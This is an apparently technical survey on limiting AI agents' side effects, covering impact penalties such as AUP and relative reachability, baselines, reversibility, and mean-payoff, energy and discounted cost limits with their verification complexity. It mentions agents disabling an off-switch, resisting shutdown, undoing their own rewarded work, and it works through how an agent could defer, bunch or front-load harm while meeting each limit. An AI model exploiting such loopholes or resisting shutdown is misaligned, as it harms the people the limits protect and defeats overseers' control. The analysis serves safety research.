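The absolute value penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If only losses were penalised, an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on lets it achieve more. In five gridworlds, AUP with a perfect model of the environment avoided the side effect every time, even though its 30 auxiliary rewards were random. Relative reachability failed in two of the five, one with an off-switch and one with a vase on a conveyor belt. Turner and his co-authors attribute these failures to its baseline and to the fact that it penalises only losses. They expect it to pass if it uses AUP's baseline and also penalises gains.

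These worlds had at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. In the task with the most random change, AUP with a single auxiliary reward caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 111% as much reward. In another task it prevented only a quarter of the side effects. In two tasks where little changed by itself, a plain penalty on the difference from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP, with some loss of reward. In the task with random change, the agent under the plain penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

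### Compared with which world?

The plain penalty failed because it measured all change since the starting state, including changes the agent didn't make. If the agent changes 40 of the network's settings over 100 steps and human administrators change 20 others, the penalty counts all 60.

| Baseline | Measured change |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 60 |
| World in which the agent never acted | 40 |
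| World in which the agent skips only its latest action | at most 1 at any step |

Under a limit of 50, the starting-state baseline attributes to the agent a breach that the administrators' changes caused. It also gives the agent a reason to reverse their work. Krakovna and colleagues show this incentive with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, agents under relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

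Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted (the inaction baseline) removes that incentive but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In a second conveyor-belt world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall and break. Under discounted relative reachability, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. An agent rewarded for closing a security hole would have the same reason to reopen it afterward.

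Some offsetting of this kind is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind itself, and a good baseline would encourage this without encouraging the agent to return the vase. Lindner and colleagues judged in 2021 that no existing baseline did both. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) takes a different approach, rewarding the agent for staying able to do other tasks later. It relies on the task's own reward to discourage harmful offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since shutdown would end the reward.

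AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized for moving the vase only at the step when it moves it, so it gains nothing by putting it back. The administrators' changes are in both worlds and cancel out, but so do the agent's own earlier changes. Its thousandth changed setting counts as 1, just as its first did, because the baseline already includes the 999 before it. If each change earns a reward of 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.1, the agent changes all 1,000 settings. Under relative reachability, breaking the $j$-th vase adds a penalty of only $2^{-j}$, so the penalty for breaking another vase shrinks as the damage grows.

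A cap on the stepwise measure is therefore just a step limit. Summing the measure over all steps gives a better limit, a path limit that counts only the agent's own changes. It still counts reversals as further change, and it needs a rule for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, nothing has broken yet, and when the vase breaks a few steps later, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it, so the measure misses the breakage at both steps. To catch such effects, Krakovna's and Turner's groups both simulate what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and what happens if it does nothing from that step on.

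Doing nothing can be dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if no one steers it, so a measure that compares outcomes with doing nothing would not penalize spilling coffee on the seats.

### From gridworlds to tool calls

Recent work uses the stepwise baseline outside gridworlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses it so that inaction carries no penalty. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which prices agents' actions as an insurer would, counts an action as having a side effect if it changes a listed external record, compared with doing nothing, in a way the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse by itself. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from weaker AI overseers,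 and adjust the penalty's weight after every observed loss. This bounds the long-run average loss, but they say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

All three compare one action at a time, so they miss accumulated change unless something else adds it up. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests agents in business software on cases where the final action looks harmless alone and is risky only because of the state that earlier steps produced. The cases were designed this way, so they do not show how often such risks occur in practice.

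*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises the broader objection that impact measures require observing the state, which is not possible with advanced agents in open environments. This objection is decisive against measuring total change to the world, but it is much weaker for a network or a database, where the owner can list the components to measure.

### What a verifier can check

The distance limit is the easiest to check with a finite model. Since $s_0$ is fixed, $d(s_0, s) \le B$ depends only on the current state, so a per-step rule can limit total change without a counter. The path limit requires the state to include the running total, as any budget does.

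The inaction baseline requires a second copy of the model in which the agent stays idle, which can square the number of states. Both copies must also receive the same outside events. An MDP does not specify a unique way to pair their outcomes, because its transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. One can still compare the two probability distributions, but cannot tell from a log of the real run whether the agent respected the limit. The stepwise measure needs only one comparison per state and action, plus any simulation of later effects.

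Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. AUP needs one value function per auxiliary reward, and the standard learning algorithm provably converges in finite models. Convergence determines the size of the penalty, but it does not limit how much the best policy under that penalty will change the environment.

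### Changes that cannot be undone

None of the distances measures reversibility, meaning whether the environment can still return to its initial state $s_0$. In a finite model, a checker can search backwards from $s_0$ to confirm that a return is possible from every state the agent can reach. The operators "always", "eventually" and "until" describe what happens along a trajectory, so this property needs a logic that can also state that some continuation exists. As a hard rule, it forbids breaking eggs to make an omelette, and it fails in any world that changes irreversibly by itself.

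Undoing changes also counts toward the path limit. If an agent has made $p$ changes and the environment is now $j$ changes away from its starting state, the agent can still restore everything only if $p + j \le B$. With $B = 50$, an agent that has only moved away from the starting state must stop at 25 changes to keep that ability. For settings that can change only once, the path length always equals the distance from the start, because no change can be reversed. A specification can therefore put a path limit on one-way changes and a looser distance limit on the rest.

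Changes are hard to sort into these groups. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) assigns 536 tools that AI agents use to five classes, from harmless reading to effects that nobody can undo, and puts 115 in the worst class. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 tools with AI help, he kept the draft class for 75 and raised it for 67. By the paper's definition, exact restoration requires that the earlier state was fully recorded, that an agent has the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

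Their experiments show that work can be lost even when the distance is zero. They had an agent edit a file and then let someone else edit it. Restoring the saved copy returned the file to its original contents but erased the other person's work. Deleting a database table that the agent had created likewise returned the database to the state it was in before the agent acted, but erased a row that someone had added since. A third method, merging the versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the later writer's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

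These restorations score as perfect under a measure of distance from the starting state, because that state did not include the later work. Such a measure can also miss disclosure, because deleting a message restores the mailbox but does not make readers forget what they read. To count a disclosure, the state has to include who has received the message, and that list can only grow.

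## Long-run averages and the early harm they permit

A budget suits harm that has to stop at some point, but an agent that must keep working will eventually use up any budget it draws on steadily. If maintaining the network takes one changed setting every twenty steps, a budget of 50 changes lasts 1,000 steps, and then the agent has to stop however well it has worked. The owner of such an agent wants a limit on the long-run rate, such as an average of 0.05 changes per step.

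The formal version of this limit uses the mean payoff, the long-run average of the weights along an infinite trajectory. Let

$$A_n = \frac{c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{n-1}}{n}$$

be the average cost over the first $n$ steps. It would be natural to take the limit of $A_n$ as $n$ grows, but $A_n$ may not have one. Suppose the cost is 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on. The average then swings forever between values near 2/3 and values near 1/3. Two other numbers always exist: the upper limit, which the peaks of $A_n$ approach (here 2/3), and the lower limit, which the troughs approach (here 1/3). For costs the upper limit is the cautious choice, so with $\nu$ for the permitted rate the specification reads

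$$\limsup_{n \to \infty} A_n \le \nu.$$

With $\nu = 0.5$, the swinging trajectory fails this test, although it would pass one on the lower limit.

### The beginning drops out

The mean payoff is prefix-independent, meaning that its value stays the same when any finite beginning of the trajectory is replaced. To see why, swap the first $k$ steps for $j$ other steps. Let $S_n$ be the total cost of the original trajectory after $n$ steps. The new trajectory reaches the same point after $n - k + j$ steps with a total of $S_n + D$, where $D$ is the fixed difference in cost between the two beginnings. Its average there is

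$$\frac{S_n + D}{n-k+j} = \frac{S_n}{n} \cdot \frac{n}{n-k+j} + \frac{D}{n-k+j}.$$

As $n$ grows, the second fraction tends to 1 and the last term to 0, so both trajectories have the same upper limit and the same lower limit.

This does not depend on the size of $D$. If an agent causes a cost of 1,000 at each of its first 10,000 steps and none afterwards, the total is 10 million. The average cost per step is 10 after a million steps and 0.01 after a billion, and the mean payoff is 0, so the trajectory satisfies every limit $\nu \ge 0$.

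Harm can also continue forever when the limit on the long-run average cost is zero. Suppose the cost is 1 at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 at all others. The total by step $n$ is $\sqrt{n}$, rounded down, so the average is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ and tends to 0. The total reaches 1,000 at step one million and eventually exceeds any fixed budget. In general, a limit of $\nu$ on the average permits a total of $\nu n$ plus any amount that grows more slowly than $n$. No finite log can show that the agent violates such a limit, since the agent could still bring the average down later.

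### The most expensive loop

A long-run average is easier to verify on a finite model than its definition suggests. In a model with $m$ states and no opponent, any long trajectory consists of loops plus fewer than $m$ leftover steps. The worst long-run average over all trajectories is therefore the worst per-step average of any loop that the system can reach.

A model can have exponentially many loops, but Richard Karp found in 1978 that nobody needs to list them. Let $D_k(q)$ be the largest total cost of any trajectory of exactly $k$ steps from the start to state $q$. The worst average is then

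$$\max_q \ \min_{0 \le k < m} \ \frac{D_m(q) - D_k(q)}{m - k},$$

leaving out the combinations for which no such trajectory exists. (Karp stated the mirror image, for the cheapest loop.) The work grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of edges.

Suppose an agent in state A can either do routine work at a cost of 1 and stay in A, or start an upgrade at a cost of 4 and move to B. A step of cost 0 then leads from B back to A. The two loops have average costs of 1 and 2 per step. Here $m = 2$, and starting from A the formula uses $D_0(A) = 0$, $D_1(A) = 1$, $D_1(B) = 4$, $D_2(A) = 4$ and $D_2(B) = 5$. For A, the smaller of $(4-0)/2$ and $(4-1)/1$ is 2. For B, the only fraction is $(5-4)/1 = 1$. The maximum is 2, which matches the larger loop average.

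To prove the formula, we can assume that the most expensive loop averages 0, because subtracting a constant from every cost lowers each of the fractions, and each loop's average, by that constant. A trajectory of $m$ steps must contain a loop, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter trajectory that costs at least as much, so the minimum is at most 0 for every state $q$. For some state on the most expensive loop, the minimum is exactly 0, because going around that loop lengthens a trajectory without lowering its cost.

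### When the environment picks some of the steps

If an opponent chooses the edge in some states, as in the energy games described earlier, the result is a mean-payoff game. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) set out the standard theory in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*. They use costs, so one player minimises the upper limit of the average and the other maximises it. Each player has a best strategy that is positional, meaning it depends only on the current state, and this strategy stays best even against opponents who remember the whole history. When both players use positional strategies, the trajectory eventually repeats a loop forever, so its average converges. Choosing the upper or the lower limit therefore makes essentially no difference in these games.

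To check a proposed positional policy for the agent, a verifier deletes all the edges the agent would not choose and runs Karp's method on what is left. The policy is thus a certificate. The bare number is not: Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding the two players' best strategies from the known values of all states is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. The task becomes easy if the solver also supplies a second number for each state, its potential. For the agent's side, potentials $b$ have to satisfy

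$$c(q, q') \le \nu + b(q) - b(q')$$

on every edge from $q$ to $q'$ that remains after the deletion. In the example with $\nu = 2$, the potentials $b(A) = 2$ and $b(B) = 0$ pass on all three edges.

### The credit behind an average

Adding this inequality along a trajectory makes the potentials in the middle cancel, and what remains is

$$c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{n-1} \le \nu n + b(s_0) - b(s_n).$$

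If no potential is negative, the total cost over $n$ steps never exceeds $\nu n + b(s_0)$. This bound is an energy objective with starting credit $b(s_0)$, where each step adds $\nu - c_t$ to the balance.

The two kinds of game are equivalent. If some finite credit $e$ is enough forever, the average is at most $\nu + e/n$ after $n$ steps, and so at most $\nu$ in the limit. Conversely, if the agent can hold the average to $\nu$ against every opponent, it can do so with a positional strategy, and then no reachable loop averages more than $\nu$. The running excess over $\nu n$ can grow only on steps outside the loops, of which there are at most $m - 1$. If $C$ is the largest cost of a step, a credit of $(m-1)(C - \nu)$ is therefore always sufficient. In the example this gives $1 \times (4 - 2) = 2$.

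So a suitable policy limits early loss, but the objective does not require it to. If the example had another loop at A that lost 1,000 each time, an agent could go round it 10,000 times, lose 10 million, and return to routine work with a mean payoff of 1. The energy objective with a credit of 2 would forbid even the first trip. To stop after 10,000 trips, the agent has to count them, which a positional policy cannot do. Such a policy would either never take the loop or take it forever, and in the second case Karp's method would find the loop. A tool that computes a positional policy for an average therefore also bounds the early loss, but a trained agent with a memory can meet the same specification without any such bound.

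The equivalence also depends on an opponent, rather than chance, choosing what each step adds to the total. If each step adds 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average converges to 1 with probability 1, but the running excess over 1 per step is a random walk. After 10,000 steps the excess is typically about 100 above or below zero, and it will eventually exceed any finite credit.

### How hard the games are

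The problem of deciding whether the agent can hold the average to $\nu$ is in NP ∩ coNP, as is the corresponding problem for energy games with one resource. Finding a winning strategy is harder than checking one. Zwick and Paterson's classical method computes the best total for a game of $t$ steps and divides by $t$. The error shrinks in proportion to $mC/t$. When costs are whole numbers, two loops with different average costs differ by at least about $1/m^2$, so about $m^3 C$ steps give the exact answer. The running time grows with the size of the costs, as it does for the fixed-point algorithm on energy games. Researchers knew of no deterministic subexponential algorithm when *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026) proposed a new method in March.

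That changed within months, with the quasipolynomial algorithms described earlier. OpenAI's deterministic algorithm for mean-payoff games appears in a preprint dated 25 September 2026, which Dorfman and Zwick cite. It was one of the 722 manuscripts released on the night of 6 October, a release Fortnow (2026) describes in *Open No More*. On 28 November, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, listed a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which the players take turns and chance may also decide some moves. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2010) point out in *Stochastic Mean Payoff Games* that these games include mean-payoff games, under the name of cyclic games. Mean-payoff games therefore have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the equivalence extends it to energy games with one resource.

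In practice, engineers mostly use policy iteration, which keeps a policy for each player and switches to better edges until none is left. It is fast on ordinary inputs, but researchers have built games that force it to take exponential time. Two papers of October 2026 explain this gap by smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the graph and the weights, and then a little random noise is added to every weight. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*, proved that with noise of standard deviation $\rho$, their versions of policy iteration and value iteration take time polynomial in the number of states and $1/\rho$, with high probability, on any graph. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, proved this for the expected running time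 of policy iteration. Their result is stronger because an algorithm that is fast with high probability can still be slow enough in the remaining cases to have exponential expected time.

Earlier work covered only ergodic games, in which every state has the same value. That excludes most models of interest for safety, where one mistake can leave the agent permanently worse off. The weights in a specification are usually round numbers, but a verifier can add noise to them. If each weight changes by at most 0.001, so does each loop's average, and the computed value is accurate to within 0.001. The result does not extend to policy iteration on MDPs, for which Asadi and colleagues cite a superpolynomial lower bound on running time even with noise.

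### Ever rarer visits

An agent can meet an average limit, like a budget, by doing nothing, so a designer will want to require useful work as well. One general way to do this is the parity condition, which gives every state a whole number and requires the highest number that recurs forever to be even. This can express that the agent keeps returning to some task. Suppose that the agent must keep reporting to its owner forever, and that each report takes 1 unit of the owner's time and waiting takes none. An agent that reports every 100 steps has an average of 0.01 units per step, and any agent with finite memory that meets the requirement has a positive average. An agent that reports at the square-numbered steps also meets it, with an average of 0, but needs a counter that grows without limit. Achieving the lowest average therefore takes infinite memory, and the agent that does so becomes less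 and less useful as its reports grow rarer. A maximum gap between reports is a better specification.

Deciding who wins such a combined game is also harder. For a long time, the running time of algorithms had an exponential factor in addition to its dependence on the size of the weights. Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić reduced that factor to quasipolynomial in *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff parity games*.

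An energy condition can have the same effect. Suppose a robot gains one unit of charge per step at its dock, at a cost of 2, and uses one unit per step at its workplace, at no cost. Each one-step trip between the two also has a cost of 2. To keep the battery from running out, the robot must charge for as long as it works, so charging and working alone average 1 per step. The trips raise this average, and it comes down to 1 only if the rounds keep getting longer, which requires an ever larger battery. With a battery of 99 units, a full round takes 200 steps and has a total cost of 202, an average of 1.01. A robot with finite memory can therefore meet a specification that permits an average of 1.01.

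### Windows and capped allowances

The usual way to stop early harm is to apply the limit on the average to short windows. For example, if an agent can change one setting per step, a rate of $\nu = 0.05$ and a window of $w = 1{,}000$ steps allow $K = \nu w = 50$ changes per window.

Fixed windows divide time into blocks of $w$ steps and allow $K$ changes in each, so they permit at most $K \lceil n/w \rceil$ changes over the first $n$ steps. But the agent can double its burst at a boundary, as it can with budgets that reset between sessions. In this example, it can make 100 changes in steps 950 to 1,049.

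A sliding window forbids this by allowing at most $K$ changes in any $w$ consecutive steps. The total over $n$ steps is again at most $K \lceil n/w \rceil$. Because changes leave the window one at a time, the model has to record when each one happened. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to place up to 50 changes in 1,000 steps, which is too many states for an exhaustive verifier to check, although a run-time gate only has to store the last 50 timestamps.

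Window mean-payoff objectives, common in game theory, are a compromise. From every step, the average counted from that step must fall to $\nu$ or below within at most $w$ steps. When it first does, the average counted from any step in between is also at most $\nu$, so the verifier tracks only one open window at a time. With non-negative costs, the total over $n$ steps is at most $\nu(n + w - 1)$. The agent can still bunch its changes. For example, one change every 20 steps up to step 939, followed by 50 in a row, gives 97 in the first 1,000 steps. Some versions impose the requirement only from some unspecified step onward. These are again prefix-independent, so they permit any amount of early harm.

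The remaining repair is to pair the average with a budget. A budget $B$ on the total cost itself would make the average pointless, since a bounded total always has a long-run average of 0. The budget has to apply to the excess over the permitted rate, which gives the energy objective once more:

$$c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{n-1} \le \nu n + B \quad \text{for every } n.$$

Under this rule, an agent that makes no changes saves up its allowance and can use it all at once. After 20,000 steps without a change, it may change 1,000 settings in a row. Capping the saved allowance at $B$ limits these bursts, so the agent can make at most $\nu n + B$ changes in any $n$ consecutive steps. Network engineers limit traffic with the same rule, which they call a token bucket.

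| Limit (with $\nu = 0.05$, $w = 1{,}000$, $K = B = 50$) | Most changes in the first 10,000 steps | Most in any 1,000 consecutive steps | Extra values the verifier tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average only | 10,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Average with a budget on the excess | 550 | 1,000 | no fixed limit |
| The same, saved allowance capped | 550 | 100 | 1,001 |
| Fixed windows | 500 | 100 | 51,000 |
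| Window mean payoff, from every step | 547 | 97 | under 51,000 |
| Sliding window | 500 | 50 | about $10^{85}$ |

The capped allowance is the best tradeoff for most purposes, since it bounds the total over every stretch of time and adds only a small counter to the model. But all of these limits let the total grow by 0.05 per step for as long as the agent runs. After 20,000 steps the agent can have changed all 1,000 settings, so irreversible changes still need a fixed limit on their total.

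## Discounted sums and distant harm

A long-run average ignores any finite beginning of a trajectory. A discounted sum has the opposite bias: it counts the first step in full and every later step a little less than the one before. With a discount factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of a trajectory is

$$D = c_0 + \lambda c_1 + \lambda^2 c_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \lambda^t c_t,$$

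and the specification is a limit $D \le B$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, one unit of cost counts as 0.90 after ten steps, 0.37 after a hundred and 0.00004 after a thousand.

### Why discounting is popular

If each step has a cost of at most $W$, then $D$ is at most $W(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots) = W/(1-\lambda)$. Every infinite trajectory therefore has a finite discounted cost, although its undiscounted total may be infinite and its average cost per step may not converge.

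The sum also obeys a simple recursion. If $D_t$ is the discounted cost from step $t$ onward, then

$$D_t = c_t + \lambda D_{t+1}.$$

The verifier has one unknown per state, $v(q)$, the highest discounted cost of any trajectory from state $q$. It equals the maximum of $c(q,q') + \lambda v(q')$ over the edges leaving $q$. The verifier can start from any guess and repeatedly recompute all the values. They converge because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\lambda$. In the earlier example, an agent either does routine work at a cost of 1 or runs an upgrade at a cost of 4, followed by a free step. With $\lambda = 0.99$, upgrading forever is the most expensive behaviour, at $4/(1-\lambda^2) \approx 201$.

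Loff and Skomra note that discounting is equivalent to stopping the process with probability $1-\lambda$ after each step. Step $t$ then takes place with probability $\lambda^t$, so $D$ is the expected total cost. Discounting also suits effects that fade by themselves. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025) gives temperature change and the charge of a capacitor as examples.

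People usually pick an AI agent's $\lambda$ for convenience, and it need not match any real chance of stopping. Suppose the true chance of stopping is 0.001 per step and $\lambda$ is 0.99. A harm of 1,000,000 planned for step 2,000 happens with probability 0.135, so the expected harm is about 135,000, but the discounted harm is about 0.002.

### How long a harm has to wait

That last figure is $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.99^{2000}$. An agent does not even need 2,000 steps to make the harm negligible. In general, a harm of size $M$ counts for less than $\varepsilon$ after a delay of $k$ steps if $\lambda^k M < \varepsilon$. Taking logarithms gives

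$$k > \frac{\ln(M/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\lambda)}.$$

For $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, the right-hand side is 1,374.6, so a delay of 1,375 steps is enough. The required delay grows with the logarithm of the harm, so a harm ten times as large needs about 229 more steps. Delay can reduce the discounted harm even when the harm itself grows in the meantime. If the harm grows by 0.5% per step, it is 147 times as large after 1,000 steps, but its discounted value is less than a hundredth of what it was.

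The remaining budget shows the same effect from the agent's side. Measured in units of current cost, the budget left after each step is

$$r_{t+1} = \frac{r_t - c_t}{\lambda}, \qquad r_0 = B.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ works like interest, at about 1% per step for $\lambda = 0.99$. With $B = 50$, an agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps is then allowed to cause a harm of 1.16 million in a single step.

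The agent needs to wait much less on the network with 1,000 settings. If it waits 69 steps and then changes one setting at every step forever, its discounted cost is $0.99^{69}/0.01 = 49.98$. It stays within the limit of 50 and has changed all 1,000 settings after 1,069 steps. With a limit of 100, it would not have to wait at all.

### One inequality, two readings

Suppose a verifier knows the first $n$ costs. All later costs together add at most

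$$W\lambda^n + W\lambda^{n+1} + \dots = \frac{W\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $W = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, this tail bound falls below 0.01 at $n = 917$. The verifier can therefore compute the discounted cost of an infinite trajectory to within 0.01 from its first 917 steps, but only because later steps cannot change the sum by more than 0.01. Even with $W = 1{,}000{,}000$, an agent could cause the maximum harm at every step from step 2,000 onward and add less than 0.2 to the sum.

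### As λ approaches 1

A factor closer to 1 pushes the problem further away:

| $\lambda$ | Largest possible $D$ when $W = 1$ | Delay that brings 1,000,000 below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 13,809 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 138,149 |

If a trajectory has a finite total cost, $D$ tends to that total as $\lambda$ approaches 1. If the total is infinite, $D$ grows without bound, but the normalised sum $(1-\lambda)D$ tends to the long-run average whenever that average exists. In the upgrade example, the normalised sum is $4/(1+\lambda)$. It equals 2.01 at $\lambda = 0.99$ and tends to 2, the average that Karp's formula gave.

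For any fixed $\lambda$, the best policy under discounting can still differ from the best policy on long-run average. Suppose a server has a leak that costs 1 per step forever, and fixing it costs 200 once. At $\lambda = 0.99$ the leak has a discounted cost of 100, so leaving it alone is cheaper. On long-run average the leak costs 1 per step and the repair costs 0, so fixing it is better. The two criteria agree only once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.995. If the repair costs $K$, the threshold is $1 - 1/K$, so a repair that costs a billion requires a $\lambda$ within a billionth of 1. Loff and Skomra state that, in general, $\lambda$ may have to be exponentially close to 1 before discounted and mean-payoff games have the same best policies. If small random noise is added to the weights, a $\lambda$ much further from 1 is usually enough, and their policy iteration for mean-payoff games relies on this.

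### A factor chosen for training

Reinforcement learning commonly uses a discounted sum with a factor around 0.99, which keeps the values bounded and speeds up learning. Designers who add a cost limit in training often discount the costs too, as in many constrained MDPs, where a policy maximises reward subject to that limit. But the network's owner wants at most 50 changes in total, with no discounting.

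A limit on the discounted sum $D$ can be a weak limit on the plain total over many steps. Over $n$ steps, every cost has a weight of at least $\lambda^{n-1}$, so the plain total is at most $D/\lambda^{n-1}$. If each change costs 1, then for 1,000 steps and $\lambda = 0.99$, a limit of $D \le 50$ guarantees only that the agent makes fewer than 1.15 million changes, when it can make at most 1,000. To guarantee at most 50 changes with this bound, the designer would have to require $D \le 0.0022$, which forbids any change during the first 610 steps.

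With $\lambda = 0.9999$, the limit $D \le 50$ guarantees at most 55 changes over 1,000 steps. A discounted limit is thus a reasonable substitute for a limit on the total when $1/(1-\lambda)$ is much longer than the deployment. However, setting $\lambda$ this close to 1 slows learning and verification, and the substitute fails if the deployment runs longer than planned.

### Discounted games

When an opponent chooses the edge in some states, the recursion takes a maximum in those states and a minimum in the agent's states. Each player has a positional best strategy, as in mean-payoff games. Dorfman and Zwick point out that anyone who knows the value of every state can find best strategies in linear time by picking, in each state, an edge that satisfies the recursion. A list of values is therefore a certificate that a verifier can check state by state, whereas for mean-payoff games the values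 alone are not enough.

For a fixed $\lambda$, policy iteration solves these games in polynomial time, but the bound grows with $1/(1-\lambda)$. A factor of 0.999999 takes only six decimal places to write but makes this number a million. Soleymani and Farina gave a quasipolynomial algorithm whose running time depends on the logarithm of $1/(1-\lambda)$. It finds the fixed point of the recursion, which is a map that brings any two guesses closer together. It also works for games with chance moves. They cite polynomial-time reductions between discounted and mean-payoff games of this kind, so the polynomial-time algorithm in Kalai's November list also solves the discounted case.

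Algorithm designers still have reason to work on discounted games directly, since mean-payoff games reduce to them. In *An Objective Improvement Approach to Solving Discounted Payoff Games*, Dell'Erba, Dumas and Schewe (2026) write one inequality for every edge and select one outgoing edge per state. They alternately improve the solution and the selection until the inequalities on all selected edges hold with equality. The selected edges are then optimal for both players.

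### Automata that compute discounted sums

Some specifications can count the same events in more than one way. An outage, for example, might count as one planned interruption or as many unplanned ones. A discounted-sum automaton handles this by adding up discounted weights along each of its possible runs on a trajectory and assigning the trajectory the lowest sum. The universality problem is to decide whether every trajectory's value stays within a threshold, and the inclusion problem is to decide whether one automaton never assigns a higher value than another. Both can be solved in polynomial time for deterministic automata, which have one run per trajectory. For nondeterministic automata, nobody knows whether these problems are decidable.

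The obvious approach is to convert the automaton into a deterministic one. Boker and Henzinger (2014), in *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata*, proved that this is always possible if $1/\lambda$ is a whole number and the automaton never gets stuck. For every other rational factor, some automaton has no deterministic equivalent. The conversion has to track how far each run lies behind the best one. This gap, like the remaining budget, is divided by $\lambda$ at every step, and a run can be dropped once its gap is too large to close. If $1/\lambda$ and the weights are whole numbers, only finitely many gaps remain, but otherwise there can be infinitely many. Even when conversion is possible, the result can be large. An automaton with 10 states and weights from 0 to 5 may need up to $5^{10}$ states, or almost ten million.

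A nondeterministic discounted-sum automaton always has a deterministic equivalent when its discount factor $\lambda$ is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but these factors shrink distant harm quickly. At $\lambda = 1/2$, a harm of 1,000,000 counts as less than 1 after 20 steps. A factor of 0.99 shrinks harm much more slowly, but $1/\lambda$ is then 100/99, which is not an integer, so a deterministic equivalent may not exist.

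Every discounted-sum automaton can be approximated by a deterministic one, because the tail of a discounted sum is bounded. The deterministic automaton's size can grow exponentially with the number of states, the digits of precision, and the digits needed to write the gap between $\lambda$ and 1. Boker and Henzinger proved that no construction avoids this growth. Automata for plain sums and averages cannot always be made deterministic, even approximately.

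Almagor and Dafni (2023), in *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable*, gave an algorithm that decides, for whole-number $1/\lambda$, whether an automaton that can get stuck or reject has a deterministic version. In their example, an automaton can either add a weight of 2 for every letter *a*, or add 3 once and read all further *a*'s at weight 0, after which it cannot read a final *b*. At $\lambda = 1/3$, the repeated weights never add up to more than 3, so the second option never gives a lower total and a deterministic version exists. At $\lambda = 1/2$, their sum approaches 4, and the right choice depends on whether a *b* will come. The problem remains open for other discount factors.

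### Hitting a total exactly

A verifier can usually compare a discounted sum with a threshold $t$ using only a finite prefix of the trajectory. Once the partial sum differs from $t$ by more than the bound on the remaining terms, later steps cannot change the answer. If the full sum is exactly $t$, however, the comparison stays undecided at every step.

The target discounted-sum problem is to decide, given a rational discount factor $\lambda$, a rational target $t$ and two rational weights, whether some infinite sequence of these weights has a discounted sum of exactly $t$. Boker, Henzinger and Otop showed that it is enough to consider the weights 0 and 1. The question then becomes whether a number can be written in base $1/\lambda$ using only the digits 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1/10$, this is possible for 1/9 = 0.111… but not for 1/3 = 0.333….

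They solved the problem for $\lambda \ge 1/2$, where every number in the possible range has such an expansion, so it is enough to compare the target with the largest possible sum. They also solved it when $1/\lambda$ is a whole number, because the digits of a rational number eventually repeat and an algorithm can inspect them. Their solution for finite sequences showed that universality and inclusion are decidable for automata over finite trajectories in which all runs on the same trajectory have the same value.

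For a factor such as 2/5, the base is 5/2, and each step multiplies the remainder by 5/2. If the result is at least 1, the next digit is 1 and 1 is subtracted; otherwise the next digit is 0. Starting from 10/21, the remainders are 4/21, 10/21, 4/21 and so on, so the expansion is 0.101010…. If the remainder ever becomes too large, no expansion exists. But the procedure might run forever without the remainder repeating or becoming too large. Boker, Henzinger and Otop do not know whether this happens for any rational number in base 5/2, and the general problem is open.

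Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) solved a stochastic version in September. They replaced the free choice of weights with a Markov chain, which is what an MDP becomes once the policy is fixed, and asked for the probability that the sum is exactly $t$. This probability is always rational, and their algorithm computes it in pseudo-polynomial time. They track the sum that the rest of the trajectory must contribute, which changes from $z$ to $(z-d)/\lambda$ after a weight $d$. They proved that the set of trajectories for which this number takes infinitely many values has probability zero, and that a finite-state machine can recognise all the others.

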